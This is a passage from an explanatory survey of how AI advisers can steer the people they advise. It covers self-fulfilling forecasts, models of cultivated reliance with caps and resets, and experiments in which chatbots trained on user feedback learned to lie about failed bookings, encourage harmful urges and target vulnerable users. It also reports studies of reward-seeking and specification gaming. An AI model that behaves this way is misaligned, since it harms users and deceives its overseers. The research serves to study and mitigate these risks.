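Suppose two advisers both report 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B. The client takes B, and both advisers have the same error, so each scores zero. If one of them then changes its report for A to the true figure of 0.70, the client takes A, because Hudson's client believes the most favorable forecast for each option. The honest adviser's expected error is 0.21 and its rival's is 0.6456, which puts the honest adviser 0.4356 ahead. The shared false report therefore can't last if each adviser is trying to maximise its own score. Overstating a bad option also fails, because the client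 would take that option and a rival reporting the true figure would score higher.

Hudson proved that in any equilibrium, where no adviser could score better by changing only its own report, the client takes the best option and hears the truth about it. The advisers also have no reason to lie about the options not taken, though small errors in those reports can remain. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring has these properties, which suggests that developers are unlikely to get them by accident. The proofs assume that all the advisers have the same information.

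Hudson also tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training program could adjust a model's forecasts to exploit their effect on a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the user's benefit levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's benefit kept rising. Hudson deliberately built the forecasts' effect on the user's choice into the training, so the experiment tests the remedy but doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead a model to exploit that effect.

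### Search and retraining

The most harmful forecasts in these examples come from search, meaning any process that compares outputs by the scores they get after people have reacted and keeps the best. Retraining only fits the next forecast to the latest results. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Retraining could therefore still end in a run, but because of the starting forecast, not because a run is easier to predict. It would never settle on the false announcement of 100%.

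Many training methods push a forecaster either towards honest forecasts or towards whichever forecast scores best, honest or not. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a forecaster that makes a prediction, sees the outcome, and then adjusts its forecast to fit that outcome better. The adjustment ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, so this method pushes towards honest forecasts. Policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, make high-scoring outputs more frequent, whatever made them score well, so they push towards the best-scoring forecast. Q-learning does too, if the system learns to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then picks the one with the highest estimate.

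If the first forecast for option A were accurate, retraining would not produce the false report, because clients would keep taking A and the results would keep confirming the forecast. But if poor early data led the first model to put A's chance at 0.04 by mistake, clients would take B, and retraining would have no new results for A to correct the error. Clients would lose as much as they do from a deliberate lie, even though no incentive caused the error.

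The search can also take place outside the adviser. Suppose a company tests two versions of an adviser, one accurate about both options and one that happens to underrate A. The first would have a live error rate of 0.21 and the second 0.0475, so a company choosing the lower error rate would release the misleading version, even though neither version has searched for anything. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selects in the same way. Hudson lists population-based training among the routes to steering, along with economic competition between developers.

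It is less clear whether a capable model would carry out such a search by itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post by Hudson and Treutlein, considers an oracle trained only on historical data. Its training forecasts could not have affected the events they predicted, so two quite different systems would get the same training score. A "consequence-blind" oracle chooses its forecast without considering the forecast's effect, while a "consequence-aware" one takes that effect into account. Their behavior would differ only after release, when people began to act on the answers. Hudson and Treutlein think complete blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. Hiding some answers from readers until the event is over may help, though. The post discusses possible systems and reports no experiments.

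Another forum post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a consequence-aware oracle need not understand itself in detail. It might know nothing about its own workings except that its past predictions always seem to have come true. If it then considered what it was likely to predict about a bank, it could treat that prediction as evidence about the bank's future and announce a run that would happen only because of the announcement.

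## How can an adviser's influence grow over a long relationship?

In the examples so far, people's readiness to follow advice stayed the same from one message to the next, but it can change, as it did for the driver who gradually stopped checking the route. Reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice, may start near zero and rise as the person gets used to the adviser. If the adviser's messages speed up that rise, the adviser could get more approval in the long run by giving slightly worse answers that make people more dependent. Oberman built a mathematical model in 2026 to find out when this would happen, how much a person could lose, and which safeguards would help.

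### How reliance changes

The model divides a relationship into rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message, and the person then either does what it recommends or acts as they would have without it. The chances of what happens next are a mixture of the two:

x_{t+1} ~ (1 − ε_t) T₀(· | x_t) + ε_t D(· | x_t, m_t).

Here x_t is the person's situation in round t, m_t is the message, and ε_t is reliance. T₀ gives the probability of each possible next situation if the person acts alone, and D gives the probabilities if the person follows the message. With a reliance of 0.2, the person follows the message in one out of five rounds on average.

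Reliance itself changes from round to round:

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ) ε_t + η(m_t)(1 − ε_t).

In each round, a share δ of reliance fades. The term η(m_t) is the message's power to build reliance, which acts only on 1 − ε_t, the part of the person's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. If reliance is 0.20, nothing fades and η is 0.01, the next round's reliance is 0.208. Flattering or engaging messages would have a high η, while a plain answer might have none. If every message has the same η, reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), which approaches 1 when fading is very slow.

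### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what they could secure in the worst case. Take any goal u, which gives every action in every situation a value between 0 and 1. The person chooses the best plan for the rounds in which they act on their own, and the adviser then sends whatever messages do the most damage. The guaranteed value is

W_u(x, ε) = max_π min_σ V_u^{π,σ}(x, ε),

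where π is the person's plan, σ is the adviser's policy and V is the expected total value over all future rounds, with later rounds counting for less. The calculation holds reliance at its current level. The person's power is the full set of these guarantees, one for each possible goal.

In each round of the paper's main example, a person chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth 0. Without the adviser, the person always does the hard task. If the adviser recommends the easy task every time, the person does it in a fraction ε of the rounds, so the guarantee is 1 − ε per round.

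The adviser's power is how far it could move events, for better or worse, away from what would have happened without it:

Dev(x, ε) = sup_σ TV(f^{σ,ε}, f^{T₀}).

The two f terms record how often the person is in each situation and what they do there, one with the adviser and one without. Both again give less weight to later rounds. TV, or total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two records give to the same event. In a single round this difference can't exceed the reliance ε, so the adviser's influence ranges from none when reliance is 0 to full control of what the person does when it is 1.

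Oberman proves that rising reliance never improves any of the person's guarantees and never reduces the adviser's power, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. This holds even for a kind adviser that always recommends the hard task, which the person would have done anyway. The person loses nothing in practice, but the guarantee still falls to 1 − ε because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. Oberman counts this as lost control, following the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will. People who care only about results would disagree, and in Oberman's overall index of loss, the kind adviser's total is zero after a credit is applied.

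### Answering or cultivating

Suppose the adviser is scored on the approval it receives each round and can send two kinds of message. An answer is as helpful as possible and doesn't build reliance. A cultivating message is slightly less helpful, which lowers approval by c, but it increases reliance. Approval also includes a term αε, because Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. An adviser that cultivates therefore gives up some approval now for more approval in every later round.

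Whether it pays depends on the discount factor γ, the weight the score gives to each round relative to the one before. In the example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01, γ is 0.95 and reliance doesn't fade. The first cultivating message costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Those later rounds have a combined weight of 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 19, so the message gains 0.19 for a cost of 0.1. In general, the first cultivating message pays if

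γ > γ* = c/(αη + c) = 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.909.

Each further message gains less, because there is less independent behaviour left to convert. When reliance is ε, the gain is 0.19(1 − ε), which no longer covers the cost once reliance reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ) = 1 − 0.005/0.0095 ≈ 0.474.

After k cultivating messages, reliance is 1 − 0.99^k. It reaches 0.469 after 63 messages and 0.474 after 64, so the adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and then answers forever. Oberman proves that this order is best, because reliance built early benefits the adviser for longer.

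The adviser gains little by cultivating influence first. If a plain answer earns 1 point of approval, giving plain answers forever earns a discounted total of 20 points, while cultivating influence first earns about 21.2. The person's guarantee falls from 1 to about 0.53 per round. In the example, the person actually suffers this loss because both kinds of message recommend the easy task. Oberman assumes that they do, so the example explains why an adviser would build influence but not why it would use that influence badly.

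If something returns reliance to zero at regular intervals, the adviser has less time to recover its costs. Oberman gives the results for 15 and 16 rounds, and the same formulas give the others:

| Rounds between resets | Cultivating messages per session | Highest reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No resets | 64 | 47% |

Even the first cultivating message loses about 0.003 points overall in a 15-round session, but it gains about 0.002 in a 16-round session. The best policy therefore changes between 15 and 16 rounds, but the effect on the person is tiny until sessions get much longer.

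When reliance fades between rounds, the threshold rises to c/(αη + c(1 − δ)). If it fades by 5% per round, the threshold is about 0.952, so the adviser with γ = 0.95 never cultivates. When cultivation is still worthwhile despite fading, the adviser may never stop, because it has to replace the reliance that fades. In one case that Oberman computed but did not prove in general, the best policy is to cultivate in every round, and reliance settles at two-thirds.

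Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction is a forerunner of these ideas. In it, past consumption builds a habit that increases later consumption. Impatience encourages addiction in their theory because the addict does the planning, whereas patience encourages cultivation in Oberman's model because the adviser does. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) and Lee and See (2004) had also described overreliance on automation and how trust in it changes as people use it.

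Oberman's theorem describes the highest-scoring policy, which real training may not find. A chatbot trained on one reply at a time effectively has a γ of zero, so cultivating would not be worthwhile if it reduced approval at all. Developers could still introduce a longer horizon by choosing between versions based on a week of engagement, as Meta did with its chatbot characters. Nobody has measured α, c, η or δ for a real chatbot, so 15 rounds is not a recommended session length.

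### Why a check at launch does not limit the loss

Users may not be protected even if a developer shows that they don't yet rely on the adviser at launch, and that no message can shift the next round's probabilities by more than the current level of reliance. Every possible message passes the second test, because if a person follows advice 10% of the time, a message can shift their behaviour by at most 10 percentage points in one round. If reliance later reaches 47%, each message can shift behaviour by up to 47 percentage points and still pass.

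A stricter limit on how far each message moves behaviour could also miss the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person already planned to do. For example, a route planner could praise a driver's usual route for months, and the driver's behaviour would not change until the planner recommended a different one.

Oberman proves that the launch level of reliance alone sets no limit below 100% on the loss, because the stopping level depends on γ. In the example, reliance at launch is always zero, but the stopping level is 47% when γ is 0.95, about 90% when γ is 0.99 and about 99% when γ is 0.999. For any proposed limit below 100%, some γ leads to a larger loss.

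The theorem doesn't imply that most deployments end this way. It also concerns a check that developers make only once. If they kept measuring reliance and intervened whenever it passed a set level, they would be imposing a cap.

### What caps and resets achieve

A cap keeps reliance at or below a fixed level for the whole relationship, whatever the adviser says, but it has to come from outside the conversation. For example, a hospital could require doctors to diagnose one case in five without the AI, which would keep reliance at or below 80%.

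Oberman shows that, with a cap of ε̄, the adviser's hold over the person can reduce what they can guarantee from their current situation by at most ε̄/(1 − γ)². When γ is 0.95, this bound is 400ε̄, while the most anyone could lose is 20, so the general bound is informative only if the cap is below 5%. The bound is loose because one bad step can spoil every round after it. In the two-task example, a mistake affects only one round and the loss per round is at most ε̄, so even an 80% cap preserves some of what the person can guarantee.

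A cap on reliance doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate it. If the cap in the example were 20%, cultivating reliance would still be worthwhile until it got close to 20%.

A periodic reset does remove the incentive if it comes often enough. The exact condition is that the number of rounds between resets is no more than

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ,

which is about 15.6 in the example. The safe length depends heavily on how quickly messages build reliance. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, τ* would be about 2.05, and even a three-round session would be long enough for cultivation to pay. A reset also doesn't limit how much influence the adviser can have within a session, especially if people begin each one already trusting it.

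Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the theorem requires the person's reliance to return to zero. Deleting a chatbot's records doesn't do that. A driver who no longer knows the way will need the planner just as much tomorrow, whether or not it keeps a record of today's trip. Wiping the adviser's memory could make its flattery less personal, and so lower η, but that is a different and weaker effect than the one in the proof.

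Neither safeguard reverses steering that has already happened. Oberman imagines a person who can move from a good situation to a bad one but can never return, like someone who sells a home they could not afford to buy back. An adviser recommends the move every round. With a 5% cap, the person has a 5% chance of moving in each round and a 92% chance of having moved within 50 rounds. Resets don't prevent the loss either if the messages also build reliance, because each session of two or more rounds carries some risk, which accumulates over sessions. The bound for caps still holds, because it covers only what the adviser can still take from the person's current situation, which is nothing after the move.

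### Does cultivating cost approval?

The trade-off depends on the assumptions that cultivating messages earn less approval at first and that reliant users give more. If reliance did not raise approval (α = 0), building it would bring no reward and the adviser would always answer. The second assumption could plausibly be wrong, because people who depend on a planner may be angrier when it sends them into a traffic jam.

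The cost c may not exist. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Some participants saw or talked to an AI that affirmed their behaviour, and others got a less affirming one. Participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

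If such messages build reliance, they also raise approval immediately, so c is negative. Even training that counts only the current reply would then favour them, so there is no patience threshold and no session is short enough to be safe. Oberman's model may be too optimistic on this point. But the experiments measured trust and willingness to return after a single interaction, which is only indirect evidence that people would follow more of the AI's later advice. They also compared two styles of answer, which gives evidence about c but leaves α unknown.

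### Can the adviser recommend anything?

Oberman uses the name "Echo" for the assumption that an adviser can recommend anything the person could do, because the adviser must be able to repeat the person's own choice back to them. Without Echo, an adviser can become less powerful as the person relies on it more. Suppose an adviser can only say "do B", but its score is higher when the person does A. The more the person relies on the adviser, the more they do B and the lower its score.

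A chatbot that can write any text nearly meets the Echo assumption, while a route planner that displays only main roads fails it because it can't recommend the back lane a driver had in mind. But the calculation of when cultivation is worthwhile doesn't use Echo, so limiting what an adviser can recommend would not by itself remove the incentive to build reliance.

### People who learn from advice

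In the model, people either comply or act as if they had never read the message. Many real people would do something in between. A driver told to leave the motorway at a particular exit might guess that there is a jam ahead and take a different exit.

Oberman shows that people who use advice in this way can guarantee at least as much as those who don't, so the upper limits on loss still hold, though they may be higher than the actual loss. The advantage disappears when reliance reaches 1, because people never get to carry out their own plans. Whether their guarantee falls steadily between those extremes is an open question.

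People can also combine advice with their own judgement. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), which concerns AI fact-checking on health questions, cites experiments in which people revised numerical estimates after getting advice. Advice they considered perfect moved their estimates almost 50% of the way towards it, average advice about 30% and bad advice about 10%. Moving 30% of the way towards every recommendation is different from obeying 30% of them. Suppose two people would each have taken 10 milligrams of a drug a day, and the adviser recommends 20. One moves 30% of the way and takes 13 every day, while the other takes 20 on three days out of ten and 10 on the rest. Both average 13, but only the second person ever takes the full recommended dose, which could matter a lot if 20 is dangerous.

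The model also keeps people's goals and skills fixed, but goals may change. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that after three weeks of using a sycophantic AI, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Oberman leaves changing goals to future work.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let skill change. Their model follows a person's skill θ and the share p of tasks that the person hands to an AI:

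dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the first equation, practice builds skill and delegation erodes it, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, people delegate more when the AI's error, (1 − θₐ)², is smaller than their own, and κ sets how fast they adjust. Unlike Oberman's adviser, this AI has no score and does nothing to encourage dependence.

If a person always delegated the same share of tasks, their skill would settle at a level that depends on that share but not on their starting skill. When people adjust the share, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation. With an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, a person whose own skill is 0.5 ends up with no skill if they delegate more than a third of their tasks at the start, and with full skill if they delegate less. A better AI makes losing all skill more likely.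 If the AI's skill is 0.8, the same person ends up with no skill if they start by delegating more than a ninth of their tasks.

Studying the AI's work helps only partly. When Huang and Vishnoi added this kind of learning, their model still had a state in which a person delegates everything and has little skill, though skill no longer fell to zero. It settled at βθₐ/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of learning from the AI, θₐ is the AI's skill, and Δ is the rate of forgetting. A person who learns and forgets at equal rates therefore ends up with half the AI's skill. The model isn't fitted to data, and total loss of skill is an extreme result of its simple equations. But it describes a way reliance can grow regardless of the adviser's incentives. Resetting reliance would not restore the lost skill.

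### People who drop a bad adviser

In Oberman's model, reliance never depends on whether the advice was any good. This is a deliberate worst case, and the adviser cultivates less when the assumption is relaxed. Suppose that each cultivating message in the main example carries a 1% chance that the person notices and never relies on the adviser again. The adviser still sends the first message, because there is no reliance to lose yet. Later messages put more reliance at risk, so the adviser stops cultivating when reliance reaches about 23%, instead of 47%. With a 5% chance, it stops at about 7%.

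People are much more likely to notice bad advice if they find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

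Reliance in these experiments also tended to start high, rather than build slowly from zero, and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. If new users generally behave this way, an adviser has influence before it has done anything to build it, and a reset would return people to a high level of reliance. But each participant had only five conversations, so the experiments can't show what happens over months.

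When people can judge whether advice was useful, a patient adviser may have a reason to withhold some of it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, modelled a person whose reliance grows almost exactly as in Oberman's recursion after helpful advice, but shrinks after advice the person didn't need. Their AI always gives correct advice, and its score is the number of correct decisions the person makes. In a simulation, under the best policy, the AI stayed silent on familiar tasks so that the person would still listen on hard ones. The person decided correctly 91% of the time, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Steyvers and Mayer have not tested the model on real people.

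Economists have long studied advisers who can lose their clients' trust. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, showed that an adviser with uncertain motives benefits from building a reputation for accuracy, and sometimes from using that reputation to mislead the client. Schottmüller (2016), in *Too good to be truthful*, analysed an adviser who earns a bonus for recommending a particular option and whose client can fire them after seeing the result. If there is only one round, the adviser always recommends the bonus option. If there are several rounds and the last is known in advance, the adviser does the same in the last one. The client therefore has no reason to keep the adviser for that round, so the adviser has nothing to lose by recommending the bonus option in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

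A fixed 15-round relationship, which removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance in Oberman's example, would therefore produce no useful advice in Schottmüller's model. The results differ because bad advice doesn't reduce reliance in Oberman's model but can end the relationship in Schottmüller's. A longer future therefore gives the adviser more to gain from building reliance in the first model, and more to lose by giving bad advice in the second. Short sessions are a sensible safeguard only where people can't tell good advice from bad, as may often be the case with medical or financial advice.

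Even where clients can leave, the threat of losing them weakens as their trust grows. Schottmüller's client may blame bad luck when a respected adviser gets something wrong, so that adviser is freer to chase the bonus. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) finds a similar pattern for an AI that reports how confident it is before a user decides whether to give it a task, and earns a fee each time the user does. Honest reporting can't last in the paper's two-round game, because if users believed every report, they would blame each failure on bad luck and the AI would lose nothing by exaggerating.

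When a single failure could end the user's trust, an impatient AI exaggerates its confidence on every hard task, while a patient one does so on only some. When trust is strong enough to survive a failure, the AI exaggerates on every hard task, however patient it is. The user can stop using the AI in both cases, but that option restrains the AI least when trust is strongest.

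## Have AI systems learned to change their advice to get people to act?

The algorithm in the diabetes trial adjusted its messages to get patients to take medicine that their doctors had already prescribed. Researchers worry more that a chatbot trained to satisfy users might learn to talk people into things that are bad for them. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues came closest to testing this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users.

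### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replied to a batch of opening messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, had written about 130,000 of these in advance, so the chatbot never saw the same one twice in a run.
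2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, ten would get each label.
4. The training program made replies like those in the first group more common and replies like those in the second group rarer. The updated chatbot then began the next round.

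The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. Nobody told the chatbot to influence anyone, and it could come across better-rated replies only through random variation in its output. The researchers ran this loop in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Support for the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
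| Booking-assistance | A request for a ticket, room or table, which the booking tool fails to make | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political-questions | A question that hints at the user's own opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

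Before this training, the chatbot gave hardly any harmful replies, except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Gemma-2, an open model from Google, developed the same problems in all three sizes tested, so they aren't limited to one model. Some of the habits also spread to settings the chatbot hadn't been trained on. A chatbot trained only on action-advice consistently lied about failed bookings when moved to the booking setting, though it had never earned a rating for lying about a booking.

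### When the user acts on the advice

In the action-advice setting, unlike the others, the user went away and acted, and the result affected how they later rated the chatbot. The user was undecided about something risky, such as smoking, gambling, extreme sports, overspending or skipping medication, and asked for the chatbot's opinion. After the chatbot replied, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated the probability that the user would go ahead, and the simulation used that probability to draw the user's decision at random. Users who took the risk came back to say they had enjoyed it, and tended to give higher ratings for the rest of the conversation.

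The chatbot could therefore raise its score by influencing what the user did, which gave it an incentive to steer the user. The researchers scored each conversation as a whole, so a first reply that encouraged the risk got some of the credit for the user's good mood later.

In one conversation, an organ transplant patient asks whether it is safe to miss a single dose of the drug that stops the body from rejecting the organ. The trained chatbot tells the patient to trust their gut and predicts that missing one dose won't make much difference. The patient skips the dose, then returns and describes how liberating it felt, and the chatbot replies with excitement.

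During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences of such actions, and the share of simulated users who went ahead rose greatly. This rise is the experiment's most direct evidence of steering, because the researchers could count the users' decisions. For most other behaviours, they had to ask GPT-4o-mini whether a reply was deceptive or harmful.

The result depends heavily on the setup of the simulation, in which harmful actions consistently led to better ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Someone who takes up online bingo on a chatbot's advice may lose money the same evening and blame the chatbot. The assumption is more plausible when the pleasure comes first and the harm much later, as with a first cigarette, because the user may give a rating before anything goes wrong. The researchers wanted to show that manipulative behaviour can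 emerge from this kind of training, and they didn't try to estimate how often it would.

They supplied the link between the action and the rating, but the chatbot had to find the wording that led to the action. It did so with a simple training method and conversations of only two turns.

The experiment provides much less evidence about whether an AI would gradually build reliance, as in Oberman's model. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training became unstable, and harmful behaviour was not significantly greater than with one or two turns. They think this is because their method works poorly over longer conversations, and they expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. That is a reasonable guess, but these experiments don't test it.

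### Two users in a hundred

Some people who talk to a therapy chatbot about a drinking problem probably wouldn't reward it for recommending a drink, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-talk setting with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their urges, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, supposedly from earlier sessions, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

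Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat everyone else appropriately. For example, it responded differently to two nearly identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife. When the profile described Mateo as receptive to feedback, the chatbot acknowledged the damage his anger was doing and asked about its causes. When the profile said he believed the chatbot's advice was infallible, the chatbot told him to yell more often.

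Having a large majority of sensible users doesn't prevent this, because their ratings only discourage bad advice that they receive themselves. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging an urge raises the rating by one point if the user is vulnerable and lowers it by one point otherwise. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would change its average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while one that encouraged only the vulnerable users would gain 0.02.

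In later tests, half of the users were vulnerable and the researchers changed the clues. In one version, the notes differed only in favourite colour, with red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with notes about gullibility. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had at first made the chatbot more careful.

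In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages and there were no notes about them, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It made many mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20% with other users. Deleting a chatbot's memory between sessions would not have prevented this, because the second reply in a conversation gave it enough information to start targeting people.

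All of these targeting results come from therapy-talk, where users rate the reply itself and never have to act on it. Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could also learn which users would enjoy a risky action and encourage only them, but they did not test this. Learning this would presumably be harder, because the chatbot would have to predict how the action would turn out for each person as well as how that person likes to be spoken to.

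Developers can make targeting harder by using paid raters, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply. It can then learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they reduced it only slightly, though they improved the chatbot's results on standard tests. One test measures sycophancy by how much a user's hint about the answer changes a model's accuracy on quiz questions. The original chatbot scored 0.14, where higher is worse. Therapy-talk training with only vulnerable users raised the score to 0.21. Adding the safety examples lowered it to 0.06, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful urges in therapy-talk.

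The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored 0.13, about the same as before training. A developer who relied on this test would have had no warning about that chatbot and would have preferred the one with the extra safety examples to the original.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before they could influence training. This often helped, but none of the four versions the researchers tried was clearly the best, and none solved the problem. In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about the subtitles. The chatbot did not mention that the booking tool had failed. It replied that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first.

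The filters failed in two ways. In booking-assistance and action-advice, they often missed the subtler nudges. An answer that leaves out a drawback can look harmless to a reader who isn't thinking about what is missing. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filters removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot learned to produce replies that they would have rejected. This may be because slightly more indulgent replies still got better ratings among the acceptable ones, and the chatbot learned to be more indulgent than any example it had learned from. If so, developers can't make ratings safe just by deleting the worst examples.

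To check whether the chatbot was manipulating people deliberately, the researchers also asked it to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had never done in training. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely stated a harmful aim. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so this doesn't settle whether the manipulation was deliberate, though the simulated users received the same bad advice either way.

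### Recommenders that change their users

A system that recommends posts or news articles has more time to influence a person than a two-turn chatbot does. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that try to maximise engagement over a long period. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to increase engagement later.

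Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram shows why this is hard to rule out. A recommender typically keeps a record of what each person has clicked on and treats it as a description of the person. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is far more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a separate node for what the person thinks. That node affects future clicks, and what the person reads can affect the node, so a path runs from today's recommendation, through the person's opinions, to tomorrow's clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical change to the records would easily remove this path.

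They also simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later content that matched their new views. Williams and colleagues could not get their chatbots to learn this kind of strategy, where the benefit comes only after users have become more predictable. The recommender learned this strategy without the outer layer of selection that sped up the drift in Krueger and colleagues' simulation.

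The simulation was far smaller than a real platform, and the researchers decided in advance how recommendations would shift opinions. They based this rule on a known cause of opinion shift among social media users, which makes it less arbitrary. Still, the experiment can only show what an algorithm does when people are as easy to polarise as the simulated users.

### Aiming at the score

Language models can change their behaviour within a single session, without further training, if they get feedback on one attempt and then try again. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, sometimes learned in this way to satisfy a task's scoring rule without doing what the rule was supposed to measure. The models had no extra training on such tasks and only reflected repeatedly on their earlier attempts. The experiments didn't involve persuading anyone,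 so they are indirect evidence about advisers. But they suggest that a feedback loop could still form even if a developer stopped retraining a chatbot.

Such gaming could come from habits that happen to score well, or from a model working out what its grader rewards and acting accordingly. The second would be more worrying in an adviser, because the model could find ways of influencing people that training had never rewarded. The two are difficult to tell apart by watching a model, since both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

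Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer a certain coding style, f, while users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

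grader gap = (how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f).

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap. The opposing preferences are essential because, if the documents described only what graders like, a model might adopt that style after inferring that users liked it too.

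Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the opposing party was the user or OpenAI's leadership. When the researchers set two other parties against each other, the gaps stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to authority. The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether it kept the promise depended much more on the grader's supposed preference in the late version than in the early one.

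Højmark and colleagues checked the measure by applying it to a model that another lab, Redwood Research, had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in scoring. The model's average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 without that training. A second model trained this way changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to do this less strongly.

None of these tests asked for advice, and the graders in the documents weren't people whose behaviour the model could change, so the results are only indirect evidence about advisers. If a chatbot generally tends to supply whatever its grader rewards, and developers score it on whether people approve of or follow its advice, it may look for wording that gets people to approve or comply. The results make this more plausible than it would be if models only repeated tricks that had worked before.

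### Training on real users

Companies already train on feedback from real people. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions, compared the predicted rate of hearts with the actual rate across ten earlier updates. The correlation was 0.95, so developers can forecast with some confidence which changes will earn more hearts. Those changes don't necessarily serve people better. Han and colleagues warn that the prediction mainly captures a positive tone, and they recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

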